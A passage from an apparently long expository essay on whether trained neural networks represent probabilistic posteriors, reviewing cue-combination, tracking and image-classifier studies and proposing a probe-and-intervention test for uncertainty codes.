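Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, explain that this simplicity depends on how nuisance variables affect the neurons. If blur makes our neurons less selective, so that the expected count for the preferred tilt is only 1.5 times that for the others, the pattern 3, 1, 1 gives 0 degrees a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.67. No fixed set of weights is then right for both sharp and blurred stripes. Echeveste and Lengyel report that experiments on the brain had confirmed linear decoding with at most one nuisance variable, such as contrast, while theoretical work suggested that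 a more realistic mixture could easily destroy it. Photographs vary in many ways at once, so there is little reason to expect a code this simple in the early layers of an image classifier.

All three tilts in this example are equally common, so the likelihood and the posterior have the same shape. Kuo and Walker (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* that in the classic version of the theory, early sensory neurons carry only the likelihood, and later areas bring in the prior. Distinguishing a likelihood from a posterior requires an experiment that changes the prior. The cue combination task that both groups used has a flat prior, so even a perfect result on it could not show that a network represents a posterior rather than only a likelihood.

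### Learning from correct answers alone

Orhan and Ma trained networks on nine tasks from perception research. In cue combination, two populations of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same quantity, and the network has to estimate it. In coordinate transformation, each population responds to a different quantity, and the network has to estimate their sum. For example, adding the direction of gaze to an object's position in view gives its position relative to the head. Other tasks included tracking a changing quantity, deciding whether two cues have a common cause, and searching for a target among distractors. In the main simulations, each network had 200 hidden ReLU units.

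The networks were trained on the true value or the correct category, with no information about how uncertain they should be. In tasks with a numerical answer, the loss was the squared error, which is lowest at the mean of the posterior. Orhan and Ma acknowledge that a large enough network with enough data should therefore approach the right estimates. They considered it more informative that small networks reached such estimates after few training examples and generalized to levels of reliability that were missing from training.

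Orhan and Ma trained one cue combination network on 50 examples, in each of which both populations had the same gain, either 5 or 25. They then tested it on all 25 pairings of five gains, including pairings in which one cue was much more reliable than the other. Its root-mean-square error was 10.9 per cent larger than the ideal observer's. When the two cues indicated slightly different values, the network gave more weight to the more reliable one, and it adjusted the weighting appropriately as the ratio of the gains varied over a 25-fold range. In their main simulations, a rule that always weighted the cues equally did far worse.

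This looks like a network that learned about uncertainty in general. But the ideal rule for this task is unusually convenient. When the prior is flat, the best estimate is approximately

estimate = Σ φ(n) r(n) / Σ r(n)

where φ(n) is the value that neuron n prefers and the sums run over both populations. Suppose one cue produces 40 spikes centred on 10 and the other 10 spikes centred on 20. The estimate is (400 + 200) / 50 = 12, which is closer to the first cue because the first cue produced more spikes. Reliability needs no separate treatment, since every spike simply gets one vote. A network that learned this rule from equally reliable cues would apply it correctly to unequal ones. Orhan and Ma offer a related explanation themselves. The correct answer stays the same when both gains change by the same factor, and beyond that, success depends on how the network's design leads it to behave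 outside its training examples.

Good estimates are evidence only about the network's output. To test the hidden layer, Orhan and Ma froze it and made it part of a larger network with a third cue, as described earlier. If the frozen layer had passed on only the estimate of 12, the larger network would have had no information about whether 5 spikes or 500 produced it, and could not have weighted the third cue correctly. The larger network performed nearly optimally, so the frozen layer must have preserved the information about uncertainty.

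Information about uncertainty survived even in the layer from the coordinate transformation network. The best estimate of a sum doesn't depend on how reliable each part is, so that network didn't need uncertainty for its original task. Orhan and Ma took this as a sign that the learned representation was general, but it could equally mean that the layer had discarded very little information. They note in their discussion that a small number of random projections of the input would preserve information roughly as well, which gives some support to the second reading.

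They also examined how the hidden layer encoded uncertainty. In coordinate transformation, stronger and therefore more reliable input left the average hidden activation roughly unchanged but concentrated it in fewer units. In tasks where the ideal output depends strongly on input strength, such as judging a common cause, stronger input raised the average activation instead. These patterns held for a readout that adds up weighted activations. With a readout that also divided by the total activation, uncertainty affected the average activation rather than how concentrated it was. A reviewer quoted in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* asked whether the analysis then meant much, given that nobody knows the appropriate decoder. This objection is serious for a brain but less so for an artificial network, because we can inspect its readout layer.

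### The functional information bottleneck

Because a copycat layer would pass the grafting test too, Kalburge and Lengyel added the requirement of minimality, which they took from a principle called the information bottleneck. Let X be the network's inputs, z the quantity to be inferred and r the activations in the hidden layer. The ideal code is the one that

minimises I(X; r) while keeping I(z; X | r) ≤ α

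The second expression measures how much more information the inputs provide about z once the activations are known. If it is close to zero, the activations are sufficient, meaning that they contain everything needed to recover the posterior. The first expression measures how much information the activations contain about the inputs. A sufficient code is minimal if no other sufficient code contains less of this information.

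For the three neurons in the table, the spike patterns 3, 1, 1 and 4, 2, 2 give exactly the same posterior, because one extra spike from every neuron doubles all three probabilities and the doubling cancels out. A minimal code therefore has the same activations for both patterns. A copy of the spike counts is sufficient but not minimal, because it keeps the two patterns distinct.

Kalburge and Lengyel define a strong probabilistic representation as a code that has discarded everything except the posterior, unlike the weak kind described earlier. In our example, a layer that kept both the posterior and the total number of spikes could be weakly but not strongly probabilistic.

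Mutual information is very hard to estimate in neural networks, so they substituted the performance of probes, which is why they call the bottleneck "functional". For the feedforward networks they used three probes:

- a posterior probe with 512 hidden units, which tries to recover the full posterior and so tests sufficiency
- an input probe with 200 hidden units, which tries to reconstruct all 100 input activations and so tests minimality
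- a linear posterior probe, which tests for a weak representation

A strong representation should make the first probe succeed and the second fail.

Kalburge and Lengyel compared the trained networks with two benchmarks. The first is the copycat, in which only the output weights are trained. The second is a hand-built probabilistic population code, whose activations they calculated directly from the correct log posterior. The copycat shows how each probe scores when a layer has discarded nothing, and the population code shows how it scores when a layer has kept only the posterior.

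### What the hidden layers kept

Kalburge and Lengyel tested cue combination and coordinate transformation with the same basic design as Orhan and Ma, using two populations of 50 inputs each and 200 hidden units. The trained networks gave near-optimal estimates, and the posterior probe recovered the posterior satisfactorily from their hidden layers. But the input probe reconstructed the inputs from those layers about as well as it did from the copycat, so by the strict standard the networks did not form a probabilistic representation in either task.

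The result hardly changed when the networks were trained on only the lowest and highest gains and tested on those in between. It did change when they were trained on the two lowest gains and tested on higher ones, especially in cue combination. In that task, the posterior became easy to decode early in training, but the layer then gradually lost information about the inputs, including some that the posterior depends on. By the end, the posterior probe did no better than a benchmark that uses the correct posterior mean and a fixed width. The network had finally compressed its inputs, but it had also lost the information about how uncertainty varied from trial to trial. Its estimates were still fairly good and only slightly worse than before.

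An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (Kalburge, 2025), tested whether the scale of the initial weights explained the inadequate compression. Small initial weights tend to produce more structured hidden layers, while large ones let a network succeed without reorganising much. Compression was inadequate at all three scales tested. With small weights, networks learning coordinate transformation compressed their inputs somewhat early in training, but they lost this compression later as the posterior became easier to decode.

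The strict test was not equally fair to both tasks. In cue combination, a single hidden layer could be exactly minimal, because the posterior depends on sums of spikes and hidden units compute sums. In coordinate transformation, it could not. With these tuning curves, the variance of the posterior for each quantity is roughly proportional to one divided by its spike count, and the variance for the total is the sum of the two. Counts of 20 and 20 therefore leave the same uncertainty as 15 and 30, or 12 and 60, since

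1/20 + 1/20 = 1/15 + 1/30 = 1/12 + 1/60

If the estimates are also the same, a minimal code must represent these three cases identically. But a hidden unit in the first layer computes its activation from a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of the two counts is equal for all three pairs unless it gives both counts zero weight. So if a unit's activation depends on the counts in these cases, it will differ between at least two of them. The hand-built benchmark avoids this problem only because no network had to compute its activations from the inputs.

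That objection does not hold here, because the posterior in both tasks depends almost entirely on four numbers, the count and the centre of the spikes in each population. A single layer could have kept those four numbers and discarded nearly everything else about its 100 inputs, but the trained layers discarded almost nothing.

Kalburge and Lengyel also tested whether a smaller hidden layer would push the network to represent the posterior, reducing it from 200 units to as few as 6 in cue combination. By their count, four numbers are enough to specify the posterior, so a network organised around it should have lost little. Performance fell considerably, and the network lost information, including information about uncertainty. However, the network may have done badly because it couldn't compute the correct estimate, even if it could represent the posterior. The estimate is a ratio, while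 the output neuron can only add up hidden activations, and six ReLU units approximate a ratio poorly.

### Was the posterior at least easy to read?

The weak standard requires only that a linear readout can recover the posterior, and results varied by task. In cue combination, the linear probe did about as well as the more powerful one throughout training. This does not count in the network's favor, because the input neurons already form a probabilistic population code and a linear probe also succeeds on the copycat.

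Coordinate transformation is a more informative task, because a linear probe recovers the posterior less well from a copy of the inputs. The trained network fell between the two benchmarks, but the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly different in untrained networks. The trained network's intermediate position therefore does not show that training moved it towards a posterior. Passing the inputs through random weights and a ReLU apparently made the posterior more accessible, and learning the task did not significantly narrow the gap further.

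Kalburge's earlier version used a less demanding test, in which probes predicted only the posterior's variance. Networks that started with large weights made the variance somewhat easier to read linearly. Those that started with small weights, which one would expect to form more organised representations, did not consistently improve on the copycat.

### Tracking a changing quantity

A network with memory seems more likely to need a posterior, since it cannot keep every input for ever. Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back into themselves, to track a quantity z over 40 steps from noisy measurements x:

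z(t+1) = 0.75 z(t) + random change

x(t) = z(t) + measurement noise

The Kalman filter is the ideal procedure for this problem. It keeps a running estimate and its variance, and at each step moves the estimate towards the new measurement by an amount that depends on the variance and the measurement noise. The noise level stayed the same within a trial but differed between trials, and the network had to estimate it from the measurements.

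The hidden layer had 13 units because a filter that uses only the last 13 measurements performs practically as well as one that uses them all. The matching copycat was a buffer that held those 13 measurements. Separate probes tested whether the current measurement and those from one, two, four and seven steps earlier could be recovered.

The networks discarded some of their inputs, especially older measurements, but far less than an optimal filter would. The posterior was much harder to decode from them than from either benchmark, and both sufficiency and minimality got worse during training. Reducing the layer to 5 units, too few to store the measurements the posterior depends on, did not change this. The smaller networks still tracked the quantity well, but they encoded uncertainty no better than a model that simply copies 5 measurements.

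A network may be able to track this well despite representing its own uncertainty poorly because most of the accuracy achievable in the task doesn't depend on representing uncertainty. After the first few steps, the ideal filter moves about 71 per cent of the way towards each new measurement at the lowest noise level, and about 38 per cent at the highest. A filter that always moved 47 per cent of the way would have typical errors about 15 per cent larger than the ideal filter's at the lowest noise level, and at most about 2 per cent larger at the other four.

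Orhan and Ma argued that tracking obviously requires a network to encode the width of its posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel's result shows that accurate tracking can occur without a good code for uncertainty, but they did not repeat the 2017 experiment. In Orhan and Ma's version, the reliability changed at every step, so a fixed compromise would have led to larger errors, and the input was a population of neurons whose reliability could be read directly from their spike counts. Kalburge and Lengyel used single numbers as measurements and a different type of recurrent unit.

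### Does a posterior have to replace its input?

The negative verdict depends partly on whether it is reasonable to require minimality. Kalburge and Lengyel give a good argument for requiring it. Inference maps many inputs to the same posterior, so a layer that has performed inference should have lost the differences between those inputs. If those differences all remain, whatever reads the layer may still have to do the inference. Requiring minimality also means researchers don't have to test nuisance variables one by one, because a code that contains only the posterior is insensitive to all of them.

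Minimality seems too strong a requirement for a general definition of representing a posterior. Suppose 100 units in a layer hold a perfect probabilistic population code and another 100 hold a copy of the input. The layer as a whole fails the test, although the first 100 units pass it on their own. Adding the copy doesn't stop those units from representing the posterior or later layers from using it. Kalburge and Lengyel accept something close to this, since they allow for weak representations and apply minimality to a particular circuit, not to a whole brain. The weak standard is more sensible for an image classifier, where a layer may have to support decisions about a thousand categories.

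In *Learning optimal representations with the decodable information bottleneck*, Vedantam, Schwab and colleagues argue that machine learning aims at generalisation, not compression, and that we should judge what a representation retains relative to the kind of decoder that will use it. On this view, input details that the next layer cannot extract do no harm. Kalburge and Lengyel's input probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, while the networks they studied had a single linear output neuron. They intend to examine how their results depend on the power of the probe, and suggest that a simpler circuit might be effectively unable to detect details that only a very large probe can recover.

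Minimality can also be too lenient. In cue combination, the number of spikes and the location of their centre carry the same information as the posterior's variance and mean. A layer that kept only those two quantities would pass the strict test, but we could still describe it as counting spikes. Uncertainty in these tasks varied mainly with gain, so we can't use them to distinguish the two descriptions. Distinguishing them requires the source invariance or probabilistic transfer that Lippl and colleagues ask for.

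The claim that posteriors emerge in these networks as a by-product of good performance fails even by the weak standard. Where a linear readout recovered the posterior perfectly, it would have done so from the inputs too, and training had not improved the readouts that were only partly successful. Kalburge and Lengyel leave open whether posteriors emerge in deeper networks or under other training losses.

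### Inferring a state and its context

The evidence for reading activations as beliefs is stronger in a richer task. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks of 100 units using only reward. Each trial begins in an unsafe state and becomes safe at a random moment. At every step the network receives a "go" or "no-go" signal and either acts or waits, and only acting in the safe state earns a reward. The signal is always "go" in the safe state. In the unsafe state it is "go" with probability θ, which changes without warning from one block of trials to the next. The network has to infer both the state and the context, θ, from the same signals.

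Suppose the state becomes safe with probability 0.1 per step, and three "go" signals follow a "no-go". The probability that the state is now safe is 0.87 if θ is 0.3 but only 0.45 if θ is 0.7, so it is better to wait longer when θ is 0.7.

The trained networks earned nearly as much reward as an ideal Bayesian agent and adjusted their waiting time within the first trial of a new context. A linear decoder recovered the Bayesian decision variable (the probability of safety minus the threshold for acting) from their activations with an R² of 0.993, where 1 is perfect. This high R² is partly expected, because a network that acts at the right moments must compute something close to this variable to produce its output.

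The context is better evidence because the network doesn't output it. A "no-go" after a run of "go" signals means the state was unsafe all along and the earlier signals were misleading, so the estimate of θ should rise. A running average of "go" signals would fall instead. Schwarcz and colleagues found that the pattern of activity most closely related to context stayed nearly constant during a run of "go" signals and rose after a "no-go", as Bayesian inference requires.

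Schwarcz and colleagues then repeated the decoding on networks whose recurrent and input weights were random and fixed. A linear decoder identified the state correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for trained networks, and recovered the context with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.92. Yet the random networks performed badly, and acted sooner in unreliable contexts when they should have waited longer. Their activity distinguished contexts well on average, but not after several "go" signals in a row, when they had to decide. Schwarcz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from decoding alone.

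The evidence from the trained networks is therefore how their activity changed from step to step, which a simple running average could not reproduce. This evidence supports something like a belief about the context, but not a complete posterior. Schwarcz and colleagues describe the networks' solution as a heuristic with key features of Bayesian inference, and they decoded summary quantities rather than the joint distribution over state and context. They did not test for minimality, so their result doesn't contradict Kalburge and Lengyel's.

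Another recurrent network came closer to representing more than one possibility at a time. In *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, a network had to work out its position from its movements and from landmarks that looked alike. It performed as well as a nearly optimal Bayesian procedure. Its activity represented two possible positions after the first landmark and only one after the second. When the input identified each landmark, the two-position state did not appear. This state resembles what a network would need to represent for the shaded disc, where two explanations fit the same picture, but a full posterior would also have to encode how probable each position is.

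### Towards convolutional networks

Kalburge and Lengyel plan to apply their framework to convolutional networks and transformers, but image-like data with a known posterior is hard to find. They suggest using generative models such as the Gaussian scale mixture, which describes patches of natural images as combinations of simple features multiplied by a shared scale. This scale is similar to the extra contrast variable in the Explaining-Away VAE.

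*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses artificial data generated by a branching tree of hidden variables, with the class at the root and the visible input at the tips. An algorithm called belief propagation can calculate the exact probability of every hidden variable given a noisy input. A seven-layer convolutional network, matched to a seven-level tree, learned to classify such data with 99.2 per cent accuracy from 300,000 examples.

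The experiment then added noise to inputs, generated new examples consistent with the noisy versions, and measured how much each layer's activations changed. The changes followed the pattern the theory predicted. This shows that the layers are sensitive to changes at different levels of the tree, but not whether they encode the probabilities that belief propagation calculates. Training posterior and input probes on the same layers would test that directly, because the correct posterior is known at every level.

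## How can the claim be tested in classifiers trained on photographs?

Nobody knows the correct posterior for a photograph, so researchers need a substitute, such as computer-made pictures or disagreement among people. They also need a measure of uncertainty from inside the network to compare with it, and have looked for one in the size of the activations, in small add-on networks and in random noise.

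### Pictures with known causes

With computer graphics, the experimenter chooses the prior, draws a scene from it, renders the picture and adds noise of a known strength. Let R(s, n) be the picture that the renderer produces for scene cause s and nuisance variables n. If each pixel gets independent bell-shaped noise with variance σ², and the nuisance variables are independent of s, the posterior is

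p(s | x) ∝ p(s) Σ p(n) exp( −|x − R(s, n)|² / 2σ² )

where the sum runs over all settings of n. This is practical for a few properties, but the number of pictures multiplies quickly. Six properties with 20 possible values each already require 64 million renders, so richer scenes need an approximation, such as a random sample of settings.

The result is the correct posterior for rendered pictures, but the classifier learned from photographs. Suppose rendered mugs are white or grey equally often, while photographed mugs are nearly always white. Given a grey patch, even a network with a perfect posterior for photographs should assign a higher probability to white china in shadow than the renderer's posterior does. Training the network on rendered pictures removes the mismatch, but then it is no longer a classifier trained on photographs. A compromise is to test how the network's uncertainty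 changes from one picture to another, because these changes usually depend less on the prior.

Researchers can also keep real photographs and make the labels uncertain. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) describes an experiment with small photographs of house numbers and everyday objects. Each photograph was left sharp or blurred at one of three strengths, and received three labels drawn at random. The probability of drawing the correct label was 1 for sharp pictures and 0.92, 0.68 or 0.52 for blurred ones, with the rest divided equally among four wrong labels. The correct distribution over labels is therefore known exactly, but it depends only on the true class and the blur, so a network could reproduce it with a blur detector and a table of four probabilities.

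### Disagreement among people

The most widely used stand-in is CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for 10,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square. About fifty people classified each photograph into one of ten classes, such as cat, dog and ship. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the labels and found that the classifiers of the time did not show human-like uncertainty unless they were trained on the human label distributions.

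More recent tests still find only a loose match between networks' uncertainty and human disagreement. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight convolutional classifiers from three families using one label per image, then compared the entropy of each network's outputs with the entropy of the human labels. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order, was between 0.24 and 0.35. On FER+, a set of faces with expressions labelled by up to ten people each, it was between 0.42 and 0.55. All eight networks chose the same class for 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images on which people agreed, but also for 78 per cent of those on which people disagreed.

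These results are weaker evidence against the networks than they appear. People were counted as disagreeing about an image if just one person out of 51 chose a different label, and that person could have made a mistake. On a scale where 1 is an even spread over all ten classes, one dissenter gives an entropy of about 0.04 and two give about 0.07. The average over all images was 0.075, and most images with any disagreement were well below that.

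The networks' confidence was also largely justified. All eight networks agreed on 5,044 images on which people disagreed, and they were wrong on only eight of them. A network trained on 50,000 pictures of this size may be better than people at recognising a blurry deer, in which case its correct posterior would be narrower than theirs. The networks' confidence was less justified on the faces, where they were wrong on about 9 per cent of the images on which they agreed and people did not.

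Votes don't directly measure posterior probabilities, because the same posterior can produce different votes depending on how viewers choose their answers. Suppose every viewer of a picture assigns a probability of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". If they all give the more probable answer, the vote is unanimous. If each viewer instead answers "cat" with probability 0.6, about 31 out of 51 say "cat". The votes also concern only the class, not the object's shape or the direction of the light.

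The choice of training objective affects how closely a network's outputs match the votes. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used joint energy-based models. In these networks the overall level of the logits has a meaning, and not just the differences between them:

p(image x) ∝ Σ exp(logit k)

The same network can then learn both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, p(x). Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks of one design, varying the weight on image probability from 0 (classification only) to 1 (image probability only). The outputs came closest to the human votes in CIFAR-10H at a weight of 0.8. Their explanation, which they call post hoc, is that people disagree most about unusual images and that p(x) captures how unusual an image is.

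Chang Ortega and colleagues also tested networks on rendered surfaces that varied in gloss, lighting and shape. The networks matched people most closely at a balance of 0.5. The study compared the networks with human judgements rather than with a posterior over gloss, which could be approximated using these images because the true gloss of each surface was known.

Results from Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that human disagreement is a poor substitute for a known posterior. They tested their own loss, MCInfoNCE, and two earlier ones, HIB and ELK, in a simulation with known posteriors and on photographs. All three losses are for networks that output a distribution for each image. The table gives rank correlations with the uncertainty that each network output.

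| Training loss | Known posteriors (simulation) | Human disagreement (photographs) | Amount cropped away (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIB | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| ELK | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

HIB failed completely to recover the known uncertainty in the simulation, yet on photographs it matched human disagreement about as well as MCInfoNCE did. ELK did best in the simulation and worst on photographs. The simulation was much simpler than photographs and used separately trained networks, so a loss could do well on one test and badly on the other for many reasons. But a researcher who had only the human labels would have ranked HIB well above ELK, the reverse of their order in the simulation.

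### Uncertainty in the features

In the photograph experiment, Kirchhof and colleagues read the uncertainty from the norm of the last layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm might also be related to confidence in an ordinary classifier, because doubling every activation in the last hidden layer doubles the log odds between classes, apart from the contribution of the biases, and so makes the outputs more confident.

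The norm also appears to reflect confidence in self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, often by matching altered copies of the same picture. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that images with larger norms were easier to classify correctly and had less entropy in their human labels. But the norm also depended on how familiar an image was. A clear photograph of an unfamiliar object could therefore have the same norm as an ambiguous photograph of a familiar one, although only the ambiguous one leaves much doubt about the scene. Many self-supervised losses compare only the directions of activation patterns, so the norm may be a by-product that no later computation uses.

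Other measures of uncertainty often don't transfer to new kinds of image. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, trained eleven methods on ImageNet, using both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and tested them on birds, cars and products for sale online. For each picture, they found the other picture with the most similar activations and checked whether it belonged to the same class. They measured how often a method gave a higher uncertainty to a picture with a wrong match than to one with a correct match, where guessing would score 0.5. The best methods scored about 0.57, while a network trained on the new classes scored 0.68. Most methods scored above 0.7 on ImageNet itself, but a method's score there barely predicted its score on the new images (rank correlation 0.09). We would expect this if the methods had mostly learned which ImageNet classes are easily confused.

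A year later, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, got better results by freezing the classifier, a vision transformer, and training a small network on its activations. The small network was trained to predict which of two pictures would give the classifier a larger loss. On the same kind of test, it scored 0.74 on the CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.50 on house numbers, no better than guessing. It also gave higher uncertainty to ImageNet photographs that people had found ambiguous, scoring 0.70.

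They then degraded pictures in four ways: blurring them, adding noise, covering parts with grey boxes and zooming in. The predicted uncertainty rose as each kind of damage got stronger, although only zooming, of the four, had been used in training. This is some evidence for source invariance, because a detector for one kind of damage would not respond to all four. However, they did not check whether a blurred picture and a noisy one get equal scores when they leave equal uncertainty.

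It is also unclear whether the small network found any information that was not already in the classifier's outputs. The entropy of the outputs did about as well on most datasets, scoring 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on house numbers. The small network only reads the activations, so its success does not show that the classifier uses that information as a measure of uncertainty.

### Noise in the units

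According to one theory, the brain encodes uncertainty in the random variation of its activity. Each momentary pattern is a sample from the posterior, so activity varies more when the scene is more ambiguous. *Modelling Human Visual Uncertainty using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether adding random variation would make a convolutional network more human-like.

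One test used an eight-layer network trained on Ecoset, which has about 570,000 training photographs in 565 classes chosen to resemble what people see. The network was right 49.1 per cent of the time without noise and 53.4 per cent with noise during training only. Adding noise during testing as well, and averaging predictions over ten runs, raised accuracy to 55.1 per cent and improved calibration.

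McClure and colleagues also tested the hidden layers by training a linear probe on each layer to separate animals from other things in 1,500 greyscale photographs. They compared the probe's probabilities with human confidence, measured as the share of fifty people who classified each photograph correctly. The correlation generally rose with depth until the output layer, where it fell. Adding noise during testing significantly raised the correlation in the deep hidden layers.

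This shows that the noisy layers contained more information about which pictures people find hard, but not that the noise represented uncertainty about the scene. McClure and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for part of the gain. Running a network without noise after training it with noise relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate in deeper layers, and averaging over noisy runs avoids this error.

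The noise also comes from a method for approximating uncertainty about the weights, and there is no reason for it to match the uncertainty in a picture. Suppose a unit has an activation of log 4 for a disc that is brighter at the top, and we multiply that activation by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The result will be negative, which would mean "dent", in only about 2 per cent of runs. If each run were a sample from the posterior, it would be negative in 20 per cent. Stronger noise would change the percentage, but the correct posterior would still be 0.8 to 0.2.

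### A complete test

We can combine these methods into a single test that comes much closer to settling the question, at least for one scene cause. The test starts with a classifier trained on photographs from ImageNet, which has classes for soup bowls, coffee mugs and vases. These objects differ in their ratio of height to width. The labels don't include this ratio, but it affects which label is most probable, so a network could benefit from holding a posterior over it.

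First we render clear pictures of vessels with different ratios and record the classifier's outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it says "bowl" for ratios below 1, "mug" from 1 to 1.15 and "vase" above that. If the network holds a posterior over the ratio and uses it properly, its outputs for an unclear picture should be the average

p(class | x) = ∫ p(class | ratio) p(ratio | x) d(ratio)

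This is an example of the probabilistic transfer that Lippl and colleagues propose. Researchers can use clear pictures to learn how the network gets from the ratio to a class, then use probability theory to predict its outputs when the ratio is uncertain.

**Matching the pictures.** We now need blurred, noisy and faint pictures that leave the same uncertainty about the ratio. Blur and low contrast remove almost no information by themselves, because an ideal observer could undo a known blur or turn the contrast back up. We therefore have to add some pixel noise to every picture after the other changes. If the rest of the scene is known and the prior is broad, the standard deviation of the posterior is roughly

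noise / (contrast × sensitivity)

where sensitivity measures how much the picture changes when the ratio changes slightly. Blur lowers the sensitivity by softening the edges.

| Picture | Noise | Contrast | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Noisy | 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Faint | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Blurred | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

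Stronger versions of each would give 0.2. If lighting and position also vary, we have to average over them using the formula for rendered pictures.

These figures describe an ideal observer. A real network may perform worse with noise than with blur, in which case its own uncertainty should be greater for the noisy picture. We should therefore repeat the test, matching pictures by the typical error of a probe's best estimate of the ratio from the layer.

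**Testing the probe on a new degradation.** Next we train a linear probe on a hidden layer's activations h to predict the standard deviation:

reading = v · h + c

We train the probe on pictures that are clear, blurred or noisy, at several strengths, and test it on faint ones. For a faint picture with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading near 0.2 suggests a code for uncertainty, while a reading near 0.05 suggests that the probe relied on signs of blur and noise. We then repeat the test, leaving out blur and then noise from training instead of faintness.

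Probes trained on the raw pixels and on an untrained network give a baseline. If they do as well as probes on the trained network, training the classifier did not produce the code. We also have to check that the reading tracks uncertainty about the ratio in particular. It should rise when a grey box hides the base of a vase, which makes the vase's height uncertain, but not when the box hides only part of the vase's painted pattern.

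**Changing the activations.** Finally, we raise the reading from 0.1 to 0.2 while the picture stays the same. A change along v could also alter the network's estimate of the ratio, so we train another probe, with weights w, to read that estimate. Let u be what remains of v after removing the part that points along w. Adding

(0.1 / |u|²) u

to the activations raises the uncertainty reading by exactly 0.1 and leaves the estimated ratio alone.

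Suppose the posterior is bell-shaped with a mean of 1.1. The table compares the outputs that probability theory requires with those of a network that merely becomes less confident, which we can simulate by halving all its logits.

| Class | Before the change | Averaged over the wider posterior | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Mug | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Vase | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

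With the wider posterior, "mug" falls from first place to last, because that class covers only a narrow range of ratios. Halving the logits cannot change the order of the classes, so we would look for this reordering and not just for less confident outputs. A random change of the same size should not reorder the classes in this way. The change that widens the posterior should also not affect how the network distinguishes an orange from a green apple, since they differ mainly in colour.

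### What the outcomes would mean

The belief interpretation would gain strong support if the probe worked on every degradation it was not trained on, and if changing the value it reads moved the outputs as the table requires. A code for blur or contrast would not explain the probe's success on new degradations, nor would a general loss of confidence explain why the outputs changed order. The result would still cover only one scene cause in one network.

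If the probe worked on new degradations but changing the activations had no effect on the outputs, the layer would contain information about uncertainty that later layers do not use, at least not in the form the probe found. This would support the information claim but not the representation claim. If the probe failed on new degradations but changing the activations did affect the outputs, later layers might have learned separate corrections for blur and for noise. If the outputs only became less confident without changing order, the activations might represent general uncertainty about the picture rather than a posterior over the ratio.

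A failure at a single layer would not be decisive, because the network could represent uncertainty in another layer or in a way that a linear probe misses. Adding u might also produce activations that never occur naturally, to which later layers respond unpredictably. Experimenters can reduce this risk by copying the activations' component along u from a real blurred picture of the same vessel. They can also include pictures with natural causes of uncertainty, such as distance or an object in the way. Kirchhof and colleagues found in 2024 that training their small network on artificially degraded pictures did not improve it, and suspected that such damage does not resemble the uncertainty in real images.

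None of the studies described above ran this test in full, though another group may have. The 2024 experiment with the frozen vision transformer came closest, because its uncertainty scores responded to kinds of damage that were absent from training. But it did not match the pictures for uncertainty about a particular scene cause or change the activations to see how the classifier would respond.

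## Where is the prior in a network that never states one?

A textbook Bayesian program keeps its prior in a table or formula, where anyone can look it up or replace it. An image classifier has no such table or formula, but its outputs still depend on how often things occurred in its training images. Simple arithmetic on the outputs can replace the old frequencies of labeled classes with new ones, but doing the same for an unlabeled property of the scene, such as the direction of the light, requires information that the outputs don't contain.

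### How training absorbs the prior

For the shaded discs, the loss that training tries to lower is

expected loss = Σ p(c) p(l) p(x | c, l) × [ −log q(c | x) ]

where the sum runs over every shape c, light direction l and picture x, and q is the network's output. The priors p(c) and p(l) appear only as multipliers. A common combination of shape and light contributes more to the loss than a rare one, so it has more influence on every weight in every layer. Nothing in the procedure assigns either prior to a place of its own.

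We can see the result by working out the correct answer in general. Let b be the share of discs that are bumps, and a the probability that light comes from above. Bayes' rule gives

log odds of a bump = log [ b / (1 − b) ] + log [ a / (1 − a) ] if the top is brighter

log odds of a bump = log [ b / (1 − b) ] − log [ a / (1 − a) ] if the top is darker

When b is 0.5 and a is 0.8, the shape term is 0 and the light term is 1.39, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A network that works like a two-entry table contains only the two totals. Someone who knew exactly how shape and light produce a picture could recover both priors from these totals, because half their sum is the shape term and half their difference is the light term. Without that knowledge, the priors can't be recovered, because other combinations of prior and likelihood lead to the same two answers.

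In networks built for statistical inference, too, the training prior is "baked into model weights" (*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, 2026). For networks that infer the parameters of scientific simulators, *PriorGuide* (2025) notes that changing the prior has traditionally meant retraining from scratch.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

Suppose the share of bumps rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the lighting stays the same. Of every thousand new discs, 740 are brighter at the top, of which 720 are bumps lit from above and 20 are dents lit from below. A network retrained on the new discs would therefore learn to output 720/740, or about 0.973.

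The old network can reach the same answer without retraining. Bayes' rule, rearranged for the old conditions, gives

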